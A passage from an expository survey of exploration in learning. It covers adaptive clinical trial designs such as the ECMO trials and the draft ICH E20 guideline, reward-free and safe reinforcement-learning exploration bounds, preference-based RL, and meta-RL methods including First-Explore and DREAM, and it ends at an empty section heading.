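A trial can protect its subjects further by giving more of them the treatment that is doing better so far. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this in a trial, published in 1985, of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) for newborns with severe respiratory failure. In ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The researchers expected most of these infants to die under conventional treatment.

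Their method was a randomised form of "play the winner", which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each new infant, the doctors draw a ball, give the treatment it represents, and put it back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add a ball for the other treatment.

The first infant received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and each further survivor on ECMO made it more likely that the next infant would receive it too. Ten more infants received ECMO and survived, so the trial had eleven survivors on ECMO and only one infant in the control group.

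Critics objected that a single death was little evidence about conventional treatment, because that infant might have been sicker than the others. The evidence was also statistically weak. If ECMO had made no difference and exactly one of the twelve infants was going to die, there was a one in twelve chance that it would be the control infant.

A second group, in Boston, assigned infants to ECMO or conventional treatment with equal probability until four had died on one of the two. P. Pearl O'Rourke and colleagues reported in 1989 that four of ten infants died under conventional treatment and none of nine died on ECMO. The doctors then gave ECMO to twenty more infants, one of whom died. If the treatments had been equally effective, the first four deaths would all have been in the conventional group about 5% of the time.

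Doubts remained until a British trial of 185 infants was published in 1996. Of the 92 infants assigned to conventional treatment, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 referred for ECMO. If the death rate in the conventional group had matched that of the ECMO group, about 24 more infants would have lived. The Michigan trial had assigned only one infant to the inferior treatment, but it didn't settle the question, and the two later trials assigned 102 infants to conventional treatment.

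### More cures in the trial, less statistical power

The urn is one example of response-adaptive randomisation, in which a patient's chance of receiving a treatment depends on how earlier patients fared. Bandit algorithms such as UCB could serve the same purpose. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, observe that clinical trials became a standard motivating example in the bandit literature, but hardly anyone used the theory to run one. They compare fixed randomisation with allocation rules from two bandit models, one with an endless series of patients and one with a fixed number. They identify low statistical power as the obstacle, meaning that the trial has a low chance of detecting a real difference.

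Suppose a trial of 200 patients compares a new treatment that cures 50% of patients with an old one that cures 30%. The power here is the approximate chance that an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level finds the new treatment better.

| Patients on new / old treatment | Expected cures in the trial | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 80 | 84% |
| 150 / 50 | 90 | 74% |
| 180 / 20 | 96 | 45% |

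The last row has 16 more cures than the first, but 20 patients are too few to measure the old treatment's cure rate accurately. The lower bound on simple regret involves the same conflict, since a player who rarely pulls the inferior machines cannot be sure that they are inferior.

The gain of 16 cures may be small compared with the later loss. If doctors drop the new treatment whenever the test fails, and 10,000 patients follow, the fall in power from 84% to 45% means almost 800 fewer expected cures among them. With only 50 later patients, the loss would be about four cures, and the lopsided trial would be better. A trial can also limit the loss by guaranteeing the old treatment a fixed share of patients, as in the middle row. Villar and colleagues propose a bandit-based rule that overcomes the low power.

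### How regulators treat adaptive allocation

Statisticians have studied adaptive allocation since the 1930s without reaching agreement. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reviews the debate and attributes renewed interest in the method to successful practical examples and its wide use in machine learning. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) describes a continuing hesitance to use bandit methods in real trials because they reduce statistical power and complicate the analysis, which makes regulatory approval harder. Its own design uses Phase III, the large trial that confirms whether a treatment works, purely for exploration, without trying to benefit the patients in it.

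The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive clinical trials in June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it for comment as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft says that response-adaptive randomisation can expose fewer participants to an inferior treatment. It also describes several risks, with changes over time perhaps the most worrying.

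Suppose two treatments are equally good, but improvements in general care raise the cure rate under both from 30% for the first 100 patients to 50% for the next 100. Of the first 100, 50 receive each treatment. The new treatment happens to be slightly ahead, so the algorithm gives it to 80 of the next 100. On average, the new treatment will then have cured 55 of 130 patients (42%), and the old one 25 of 70 (36%). The difference arises only because a larger share of the new treatment's patients arrived after care had improved.

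The draft therefore requires sponsors to specify and justify the allocation procedure in advance, and to use an analysis that controls false positives. One approach it describes changes the allocation only once or a few times and combines the evidence from each stage using weights fixed beforehand. In the example, a comparison within each stage would show no difference. The draft discourages the non-random version of play the winner, which repeats a treatment after a success and switches after a failure, because doctors could predict the next patient's treatment and the risk of bias is high.

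Drug companies and European industry groups objected that the draft E20 guideline requires more justification for an adaptive trial than for a conventional one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. Berry Consultants, a statistical consultancy with a commercial interest in the matter, complained that the draft portrays adaptive trials in general as less informative, which the firm says is true only of badly designed ones. E20 was apparently still a draft after the ICH assembly of June 2026, since the only final guideline in Swissmedic's report, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, is an annex on good clinical practice.

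### Consent and equipoise

Anscombe's formula treats patients as interchangeable, so a loss to one patient is worth accepting if it prevents a larger expected loss among others. This is harmless when one gambler makes all the pulls and keeps all the winnings. In a trial, however, exploration can give some patients a worse treatment, and most of them don't benefit from what is learned.

Researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. While that uncertainty lasts, no participant receives care known to be inferior. But useful evidence from the trial tends to end it, and if $N$ is large enough, following the formula would mean continuing the trial long afterward.

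With a million patients and the same two treatments, which cure 60% and 40%, a trial of 100 pairs has an expected loss of over 400 cures. A trial of 200 pairs, which is close to the best size, has an expected loss of about 45. After the first 100 pairs, the better treatment is ahead in all but about 0.2% of trials. The second 100 pairs would give another hundred people the worse treatment, which was almost certainly already behind, and about 20 fewer of them would be cured. Their doctors would have difficulty defending this to them as medical care, even though the extra pairs save several hundred expected cures later.

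Consent helps only partly. Researchers can ask trial participants beforehand, whereas nobody asks the outsiders whom an AI system harms during training. But participants can consent only to risks they know about, and someone who saw the results of the first 100 pairs would probably refuse to join the second 100. Sponsors normally keep interim results confidential to protect the trial, and the E20 draft relies on an independent monitoring committee that can see the results and has a duty to protect individual participants. In the ECMO trials, the patients could not consent at all. In Boston, the doctors asked only the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, so parents in the control group did not know their child was in an experiment.

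Statisticians have tried to build these concerns into the model. Jobjörnsson and Christensen say that critics often find that Anscombe's formula gives too little weight to ethics, and that Chernoff and Petkau responded in 1985 by adding ethical costs. The simplest way is to raise $c$, the weight of losses during learning. If a lost cure inside the trial counts five times as much as one outside it, the best trial for 10,000 patients shrinks from about 100 pairs to 64. But for any fixed $c$, a large enough population can still justify a long trial. Petkau's 1987 version instead requires the trial to stop before it reaches a fixed fraction of the patient horizon, but that limit also rises in proportion to $N$. Equipoise, by contrast, depends on what doctors already know about the two treatments, not on how many people might benefit later.

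## Exploring an environment before any goal is given

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an agent that explores an environment without any reward and is given a goal only afterwards. The agent isn't scored while it explores, so exploring and performing are completely separate. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers know from the start what counts as success, even if they don't know which treatment achieves it.

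Exploring before a goal is given is useful in practice because engineers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error. If they reward a walking robot for speed, it may learn to throw itself forward, so they add a penalty for falling and train it again. The robot's body and the floor haven't changed, so if the robot has already recorded how its surroundings respond to each action, engineers can reuse that data for every later version of the reward.

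The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps. In the exploration phase, the agent runs a number of episodes and records the states and actions. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function that gives between 0 and 1 point per step, and must use its records to compute a policy whose simple regret over an episode is at most $\epsilon$. This has to hold for every reward function at once, even one that an adversary picks after inspecting the data. An exploration method is better if it needs fewer episodes.

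### Why random actions fail

A combination lock might have 20 steps, with two buttons to choose from at each. The right button moves the lock to its next position, and the wrong one jams it until the episode ends. Only one of the $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences opens it. An agent that presses buttons at random needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to open the lock, and each extra step doubles that average. After 1,048,576 episodes, the agent still has a 37% chance of never having opened the 20-step lock.

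A reward for opening the lock doesn't help such an agent until it has opened the lock once by luck. Jin and colleagues say that essentially all standard algorithms in practical use at the time explored by taking random actions or some variant of this.

An agent that can see the lock's position does far better, because it can repeat the presses it knows are right and then try a new one. Every failed episode reveals the right button for at least one position, so the agent opens the lock by the 21st episode. It can do this without any reward, using a record of where it has been and a rule for going somewhere new.

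### The algorithm

The lock is easy because each button always has the same effect. In general an action leads to different states with different probabilities, and the agent has to estimate them. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each state $s$ and each step $h$, it invents a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for everything else. It trains on this reward with an existing learning algorithm called EULER, and keeps all the policies that EULER tries.
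2. It then runs many more episodes. For each one it draws a kept policy at random, follows it, and records what happens.
3. From these records it estimates the probability of each transition, as the fraction of times that an action in a given state led to a given next state.
4. When a reward function arrives, it computes a good policy for the estimated environment. It can use value iteration, for example, which finds the best actions for the last step first and then works backwards.

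EULER is designed to keep cumulative regret low, so the algorithm relies partly on a method built for the other standard. However, the regret that EULER limits is measured only on the invented rewards. Training a policy to reach $s$ does not teach it to try different actions there, so before the second step the algorithm modifies the policy to choose actions at random in $s$.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can never collect enough data about them. At each step, the algorithm ignores any state that every policy reaches with probability less than $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and the agent can lose at most $H$ reward by visiting an ignored one, so ignoring them all reduces the expected reward by at most $SH \cdot \delta \cdot H = \epsilon/2$.

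For each remaining state and step, the algorithm draws a policy aimed at that pair with probability $1/(SH)$. With enough training, these policies reach their target at least half as often as the best possible policy would, and they then take any particular action with probability $1/A$. The random mixture of policies therefore tries each action in each of these states at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as any other policy could. The lock has 22 states, counting "open" and "jammed", so the agent reaches the last position and presses the right button at least once in 1,760 episodes on average. With random presses, it would do so about once in a million episodes.

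Given enough exploration data, the estimated environment predicts the value of every policy to within $\epsilon$, whatever the reward. If the planner finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in the estimated environment, that policy is within $3\epsilon$ of the best in the real one, because the estimate may undervalue the best policy by up to $\epsilon$ and overvalue the chosen policy by up to $\epsilon$.

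### The price of not knowing the reward

Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors and a second term that matters less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. For a single reward known in advance, $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ is enough. Not knowing the reward thus multiplies the number of episodes by $S$, the number of states.

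A simple case shows where this factor comes from. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If a known reward pays one point in 50 particular rooms, the agent's estimate of the average payoff is typically off by about 0.004. But if an adversary places the reward after seeing the data, it can choose the rooms that came up more often than expected, and the estimate is then off by about 0.04, ten times as much. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so the agent needs 100 times as many trials to be equally accurate, a factor equal to the number of rooms.

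Later work made the bound depend less on episode length. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the first algorithm wastes episodes because it learns to reach only one state at a time. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) avoids this by directly reducing uncertainty about all policies and rewards together, which lowers $H^5$ to $H^4$. Ménard and colleagues reached $H^3$ in 2021 by giving the agent a stronger incentive to try rarely used actions first. For 20-step episodes, going from $H^5$ to $H^3$ divides the bound by 400.

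Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no algorithm can improve on $H^3$ if the transition probabilities may change from step to step. In their worst case, the agent can wait at the start for any number of steps, and a reward specified later may require it to leave at any particular step, so it has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each one. If the probabilities stay the same throughout the episode, $H^2$ is enough, which matches the original lower bound.

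Ridel and Cohen also study an agent that knows in advance that the reward will come from a fairly short list. The extra factor $S$ then disappears, because no adversary can fit the reward to the errors in the data. An earlier algorithm had already removed this factor, but its bound contained a second term that dominated unless $\epsilon$ was tiny. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, $\epsilon$ had to be below about 0.0000001 points, compared with 0.01 for the new algorithm. Even without such a list, an agent that doesn't know the reward can sometimes avoid extra exploration. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims this for linear Markov decision processes, in which known features of each state and action determine the transition probabilities.

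All these figures describe worst cases, and they are of little use for a small problem. For the 20-step lock and an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, the formula $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ gives about 31 million episodes, far more than random pressing needs. But for a 40-step lock, the formula gives about 900 million episodes, while random pressing takes about 1.1 trillion on average.

### What happens to the agent while it explores

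The proofs depend on the environment resetting after every episode. If a jammed lock stayed jammed, half of all agents would learn nothing more after their first press. The worst cases of Jin and colleagues contain many end states that no action can leave, but the agent escapes these traps when the episode ends.

The algorithm also treats every state as worth visiting. Suppose a household robot can end up broken at the foot of the stairs. Somebody might later reward that state, so the algorithm spends a batch of episodes learning to reach it as reliably as possible. With 100 states and 20 steps, the mixture then visits the state at least 1/4,000 as often as the policy that reaches it most often. If some policy always falls, a million episodes in the second step of the algorithm will include at least 250 falls on average, each requiring a repair.

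Reward-free exploration thus needs the first two of the three assumptions behind a separate exploration phase, that harm during learning doesn't count and that the world can be reset. It relaxes the third by allowing the agent to be given any goal later, as long as its actions still have the same effects as when it explored.

### Exploring under a safety limit

In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) try to avoid assuming that harm doesn't matter. Their agent still receives no reward while exploring, but it knows a cost function, which gives the harm done by each action in each state. They scale costs so that no episode's total cost can exceed 1. In every exploration episode, the agent must use a policy whose expected total cost is at most some limit $\tau$.

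An agent that starts with no information cannot meet this requirement, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, just as it cannot be sure of avoiding traps. The algorithm in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) guarantees only that the fraction of episodes with serious violations shrinks toward zero.

Huang and colleagues instead give the agent a baseline policy that is already known to be safe, with an expected cost below the limit by a known margin $\kappa$. They argue that engineers often have one, such as a rule-based driving program or the settings that human experts use for a mobile phone network. Their method, SWEET, works as follows:

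1. The agent follows the baseline policy and uses the data to estimate the environment.
2. For any policy, it can now calculate an estimated cost and a margin of error. It sticks to the baseline until its estimate of the baseline's own cost is accurate enough.
3. From then on, it considers every policy whose estimated cost plus margin of error is within the limit, and follows the one it is most uncertain about.
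4. It stops when even the most uncertain of these policies is well understood, and then waits for a reward.

The final policy may need to be one that the limit ruled out during exploration, for instance because a different limit applies later. SWEET can still learn about such a policy by mixing it with the baseline, so that the agent follows the risky policy in only a small share of episodes. This keeps the average cost within the limit but slows data collection on the risky policy.

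This also shows how weak the safety guarantee can be. Suppose the baseline crashes in 1% of episodes and the constraint limits the expected crash rate to 5%. Once its estimates are accurate, the agent may spend about 4% of episodes following a policy that always crashes. A thousand episodes could then include 50 crashes without violating the constraint. Such a limit may be reasonable for a delivery robot that someone can replace, but it would have to be very close to zero for a car with passengers.

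A limit close to zero makes exploration much slower. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. If only exploration has to be safe, the bound on the number of episodes is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\right)$$

Without any constraint, the bound is $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$. (The power of $H$ is lower than before because Huang and colleagues scale rewards to a total of at most 1 per episode.) The two bounds grow in the same way with the number of states, actions and steps and with the required accuracy, which is the basis for the claim in the title. But the constraint multiplies the main term by $1/\Delta^2$. If the baseline in the example is also the safest policy, $\Delta$ is 0.04 and the factor is 625. With a limit of 1.1% instead of 5%, the factor is a million. These are upper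 bounds, so a better algorithm might need fewer episodes. Still, "nearly no additional" is a fair description only when the safest policy stays well below the limit.

Every episode also still begins with a reset to the same state. A crash that destroyed the robot would incur a cost of 1, like any other crash, and the robot would still start the next episode.

Other researchers have defined the limit differently. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) adds up how far the agent exceeds the safety limit at each step, so a safe episode can't make up for a dangerous one. Its algorithm for reward-free exploration is designed to keep this total small. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) accepts poor performance while the agent learns but requires safety in every episode. This splits the first assumption in two, since lost reward may be unimportant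 during learning even when injuries and damage matter.

### Asking people for their preferences afterwards

For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward function. People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm infers a reward from many such comparisons. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so it helps if the agent gathers its attempts before anyone has to judge them.

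*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) uses the exploration technique of Jin and colleagues to explore the environment before any reward is given. A human teacher answers questions about the reward in the explored region only after this phase ends. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows the same order, but has people compare attempts. Earlier algorithms alternated between making new attempts and asking new questions, so people had to be available throughout. If all the attempts are collected first, many people can compare them at the same time.

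Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) show in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* how a single change separates exploring from performing. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights, and that people choose the better of two attempts more reliably when the total rewards differ more. Under this assumption, people pick the better attempt 73% of the time when the totals differ by one point, and 95% of the time when they differ by three.

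In each round, the algorithm estimates the weights from all the answers so far, draws random weights, and trains a policy for them. It then asks a person to compare an attempt by this policy with one by the previous policy. The version that keeps cumulative regret low centres the random weights on the current estimate, so the agent mostly does what people seem to like. The pure-exploration version centres them on zero, so the agent ignores what people have said and pursues whatever combination of features it has the least data on. Its behaviour may stay bad throughout training, and its cumulative regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, but its final policy is provably close to optimal.

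The simple regret of the pure-exploration version's final policy shrinks like $\sqrt{d^3/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how people answer. The low-regret version has cumulative regret of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$, so picking one of its policies at random gives a guarantee of the same order on average. Pure exploration performs worse while learning, and the only advantage shown by the proofs is that its guarantee applies to one particular policy. It also has a practical advantage, because its choice of what to try never depends on the answers. In principle, people could therefore make all the comparisons at the end, although the published version asks for one in every round.

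A second algorithm in the same work collects human judgments in batches. It gathers pairs of attempts until they contain substantially more information than before, then picks the most informative pairs, has people judge them in parallel, and starts the next batch with an updated estimate. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this algorithm on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. It did about as well as ordinary training with the true reward, and needed far fewer comparisons than the version that asked every round. The task's built-in reward function supplied the answers in place of people. The experiment supports asking in batches, but it doesn't test pure exploration, because every version in the main comparison was a low-regret one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) also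 studies learning from comparisons, with simple regret as the measure.

When people judge an agent's real-world attempts afterwards, they can object to something dangerous only once the agent has done it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) has people judge imagined attempts instead. Its method first learns a model of the environment from existing recordings, uses the model to generate attempts, and asks people which they prefer and why. It then infers a reward from the answers and uses that reward to plan. This lets people reject crashing, for example, without the agent having to crash. But the model has to predict crashes correctly, and it has little to learn from if the recordings contain none.

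## First-Explore and other agents with a separate policy for exploring

The reward-free algorithms start with no information about a new environment, so they have to try everything. Meta-reinforcement learning is meant to make exploration much faster by first training an agent in many related environments. A robot that has practised in a hundred kitchens can learn that food is usually in fridges and cupboards, and may then need only a few minutes to find the ingredients in the next kitchen.

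The training algorithm picks an environment at random, lets the agent play a series of $n$ episodes in it, and then adjusts the agent's neural network. The agent remembers earlier episodes in the series, so in the fifth episode it can use what it found in the first. After training, the network no longer changes, and the agent learns about a new environment only by remembering what happened there. The exploration in its early episodes is therefore part of the final policy.

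Designers can judge such an agent by its total reward over the series of episodes or by its reward in the last one alone. Norman and Clune use the total in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023; NeurIPS 2024). They found that an agent can reach a higher total if it is trained without regard to the reward it gets while exploring.

### How training can teach an agent not to explore

One of their test environments is a dark room, a grid of 9 by 9 squares with eight hidden objects. Each object is worth between −4 and 2 points, with every value equally likely. A third of them are treasures worth 1 point on average, and the rest are traps that cost 2 points on average, so stepping on an unknown object loses 1 point on average. But the objects reappear in every episode, and an agent that remembers a treasure can collect it again. If it returns $r$ times to each treasure it finds, and never to a trap,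 the expected total from each new object is

$$-1 + \frac{r}{3}$$

Exploring therefore yields an expected gain only if the agent returns more than three times. A series has ten episodes, so the agent can return up to nine times, and nine returns give an expected gain of 2 points per object.

An untrained agent moves at random and rarely goes back to a treasure, so it loses points by exploring. The training algorithm makes actions that led to low totals less frequent, so the agent learns to stand still, which earns zero. It then finds no more treasures and gets no practice in returning to them, so further training doesn't teach it the value of exploring.

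Total reward may still be the right goal despite this failure. RL², a standard method from 2016, trains a network with memory to maximise total reward. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if this training fully succeeds, the network approximates the best possible policy for an agent that knows how common each kind of environment is. That policy explores whenever exploring is worthwhile, but training can get stuck long before finding it.

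### The two policies of First-Explore

First-Explore trains an explore policy, which only gathers information, and an exploit policy, which only tries to score. Both use the same transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and differ only in its last layer. Training in one environment works as follows:

1. The explore policy plays an episode. It can see the record of all earlier exploratory episodes in this environment, and the new episode joins the record.
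2. The exploit policy reads the record and plays one episode for points. This episode does not join the record.
3. The algorithm compares the exploit policy's score with its best score so far in this environment, or with a preset baseline the first time. If the new score is at least as high, the exploit episode counts as good. If it is strictly higher, the exploratory episode just before it counts as good too.
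4. After repeating these steps for the rest of the series, the algorithm trains new versions of both policies to imitate the good episodes. The new versions replace the old ones at regular intervals.

In the dark room, with a baseline of 0, the first exploratory episode might find only a trap. The exploit policy then avoids the trap and scores 0, so its episode counts as good but the exploratory one does not. If the second exploratory episode finds a treasure worth 1.5 points and the exploit policy collects it, both episodes count as good. The exploratory episode would count as good even if the agent had stepped on a −4 trap on the way, because the comparison ignores that episode's own score. The exploit policy may beat its record by luck, so the labels are correct only on average.

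The explore policy therefore has no incentive to stand still, however bad the exploit policy is at first. Its early moves are random, so it sometimes finds a treasure, which gives the exploit policy something to learn from.

Norman and Clune choose the number of exploration episodes, $k$, only after training. They test each candidate $k$ on new environments, with the explore policy playing the first $k$ episodes and the exploit policy the remaining $n-k$, and keep the value with the highest average total reward. This search needs no retraining. Losses during exploration first count at this stage, so if they are large, the search will tend to choose a small $k$.

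An exploratory episode gets credit only for the exploit episode directly after it, which can lead to poor planning. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who has four days to explore a plain and must start from its centre each morning. Walking outward in a spiral covers as much ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain, but the explorer then has to cross familiar ground on the following days. Searching a quarter each day covers the whole plain without repetition. Norman and Clune suggest giving an exploratory episode credit for all later exploit episodes, but they didn't test this.

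### Results when exploring is costly and when it is free

Norman and Clune tested First-Explore in three kinds of environment. The simplest is a row of ten slot machines with 100 pulls. The first machine always pays 0.5. The other nine have average payouts drawn from a bell curve centered on 0, and the best of them averages about 1.5 per pull. Trying an unknown machine instead of the first one gives up half a point on average. In a second version, the first machine pays 0, so trying the others does not lower the expected reward. Another of the environments, the dark room, also has a second version, in which every object is worth between 0 and 2 points.

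The third environment is a randomly generated maze with three marked places. Each has a 30% chance of being worth 1 point and is otherwise worth −1, and only the first one the agent reaches in an episode counts. The agent senses walls and marked places through 15 distance readings, but it can't see which places are worth 1 point. Over four episodes, perfect play would earn at most 0.64 points on average.

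Norman and Clune mainly compare First-Explore with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, which each train a single policy on total reward. VariBAD also estimates what kind of environment it is in, and HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new states that gradually falls to zero during training. On the slot machines, they also ran UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each machine from its current beliefs and pulls the machine with the highest. The table gives mean total rewards.

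| Method | Machines, costly | Machines, free | Dark room, costly | Dark room, free | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |

The slot machines show the effect most clearly. Raising the first machine's payout from 0 to 0.5 cut RL²'s total by more than half, even though the change can only increase the available reward. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first machine, for a total of exactly 50. First-Explore tried machines for about ten pulls and then stayed with a good one. It did slightly better than UCB and Thompson sampling, but UCB is designed for players who don't know how payouts are distributed, whereas First-Explore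 had seen many such rows of machines in training.

In the costly dark room, RL² and VariBAD hardly moved, while HyperX moved more but mostly over squares it had already visited. First-Explore explored for two episodes and then collected what it had found. Its total of 2.0 is higher than 1.78, the most an agent could expect from one perfect exploratory episode followed by nine perfect exploit episodes. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot in all five runs.

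The single-policy methods trained for less time in the dark room and the maze, about 10 hours per run compared with 50 to 75 for First-Explore. Norman and Clune checked that this didn't explain the dark-room result. RL² and VariBAD almost immediately settled on standing still, and HyperX did no better with ten times as much training.

First-Explore also outperformed the other methods when exploring did not reduce reward, so part of its advantage must have another cause. It used a different network and training procedure from the other methods, and Norman and Clune claim an advantage only where exploring reduces reward. They left VariBAD and HyperX out of the slot-machine comparison because both did badly even in the version where exploring did not reduce reward. The maze had no such version, so the reward lost by exploring is only the most likely explanation for the failures there.

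### E-RL² and the coupling problem

Five years earlier, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in meta-training doesn't need to maximize its reward in its first episodes. Their method, E-RL², makes one change to RL². The agent still sees its rewards in the exploratory episodes, but they count as zero when the network is updated. They fixed the number of exploratory episodes at three and measured performance only in the two that followed, so rewards lost while exploring didn't count toward the score.

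They tested it in "Krazy World", a grid of coloured tiles whose meanings change from one world to the next. RL² tended to find one rewarding tile and then stop exploring, while E-RL² had the best final results. They also measured how often the agent died on "death squares", which end the episode. According to Stadie and colleagues, an efficient agent steps on this kind of tile exactly once and then avoids it. This makes sense in a game where the agent starts the next episode alive again.

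E-RL² removes the penalty for exploring but also gives the agent less feedback. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ignoring early rewards makes rewards sparser, though it may help when immediate rewards deter the agent from exploring. A single network still has to learn to explore from the success of its later episodes, and to learn which exploratory episode led to that success.

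*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes what it calls the coupling problem. A robot chef has to find the ingredients before it can learn to cook with them, but it gets credit for finding them only if it can already cook. Early in training it can do neither. If it happens to find the flour and then burns the cake, the low score makes it less likely to look for flour next time.

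They calculated the delay this causes in a simple case where one exploratory action reveals all the information the agent needs. At first the agent can't use the information, so the action looks worthless and the agent takes it only by chance. If there are eight actions and the agent chooses at random one time in ten, it takes the exploratory action about once in 80 episodes, and it needs many such episodes to learn to use the information.

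### DREAM

The solution that Liu and colleagues propose, called DREAM, gives the agent an identification number for each training environment, such as "kitchen 17". Training has two parts:

1. The exploit policy receives a short code computed from the identification number. It can therefore learn where the flour is in kitchen 17 without any exploring. A penalty on the amount of information in the code makes the algorithm discard details that don't affect the score, such as the colour of the walls.
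2. The explore policy learns to gather the information that the code contains. A decoder tries to reconstruct the code from what the agent has seen so far, and the explore policy earns a reward at each step for improving the reconstruction.

If $z$ is the code and $\tau_t$ is everything the agent has seen up to step $t$, the reward for a step is the average of

$$\log \frac{q(z \mid \tau_{t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_t)} - c$$

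where $q$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct code, and $c$ is a small charge for each step. Opening the right cupboard earns a reward immediately, even if the robot can't cook yet. In a new kitchen, where no identification number is available, the decoder's guess takes the place of the code.

In a test with a grid of bus stops, the agent had to find out where each coloured bus went, either by riding it or by reading a map. DREAM learned to do both and then took the right bus straight to its goal. Although E-RL² wasn't penalized for exploring, it walked to the goal without exploring and scored no better than the best policy that never explores.

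First-Explore's two policies also depend on each other, because the explore policy gets credit only when the exploit policy improves. DREAM removes this dependence, but Norman and Clune object that it relies on memorising each training environment by its number. It may therefore have difficulty when every training environment is new, and it can't build up skills by moving from easy environments to harder ones. They didn't run DREAM or E-RL², so their experiments don't show which of the three methods explores best.

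DREAM's proof of optimality assumes ergodic environments, which have no traps. Liu and colleagues say that more exploratory episodes would make this assumption unnecessary. That is true if every episode begins with a reset, as theirs do, but a robot that breaks in the first episode can't explore in a second.

### Exploring where mistakes are dangerous

Norman and Clune acknowledge that First-Explore could be unsafe in some environments, though they note that many, such as simulations, are safe. Its explore policy isn't trained to avoid negative rewards, so penalising a dangerous action has almost no effect on it. Their example is a robot chef that tries out a new recipe in someone's home and makes mistakes that damage the kitchen or endanger people.

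As a remedy, they suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training, though they did not try it. They think the result might even be safer than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent would have learned to avoid dangerous actions before it entered a new environment.

The dark room gives an idea of how well it could work. Let the explore policy's score be the improvement in the next exploit episode minus $\lambda$ times the points lost to traps, and let $q$ be the chance that the exploit policy collects a treasure it knows about. A new object improves the next exploit episode by $q/3$ points on average, and it costs $4/3$ points in trap losses. Exploring then raises the score only if

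$$\lambda < \frac{q}{4}$$

For an untrained exploit policy, $q$ is close to 0, so the agent would learn to stand still under even a small penalty. Crediting each exploratory episode with nine later exploit episodes would help, but with trap losses at full weight ($\lambda = 1$), $q$ would still have to exceed 4/9. Under ordinary training on total reward, $q$ only has to exceed 1/3, and the single-policy methods never reached that. So in this room, penalizing trap losses at full weight brings back the failure that First-Explore was designed to avoid.

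The penalty is more likely to work if the agent can recognise danger in advance. Traps in the dark room are invisible, so the agent can avoid them only by not exploring. A hot stove looks much the same in every kitchen, so a robot could learn to keep away from it while still opening cupboards. But it would learn this by touching hot stoves during meta-training, which took a million updates in the dark room and is realistic only in simulation. Neither the penalty nor a fixed limit on harm during meta-training would protect against dangers that the simulation leaves out.

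### A separate exploration phase for clinical agents

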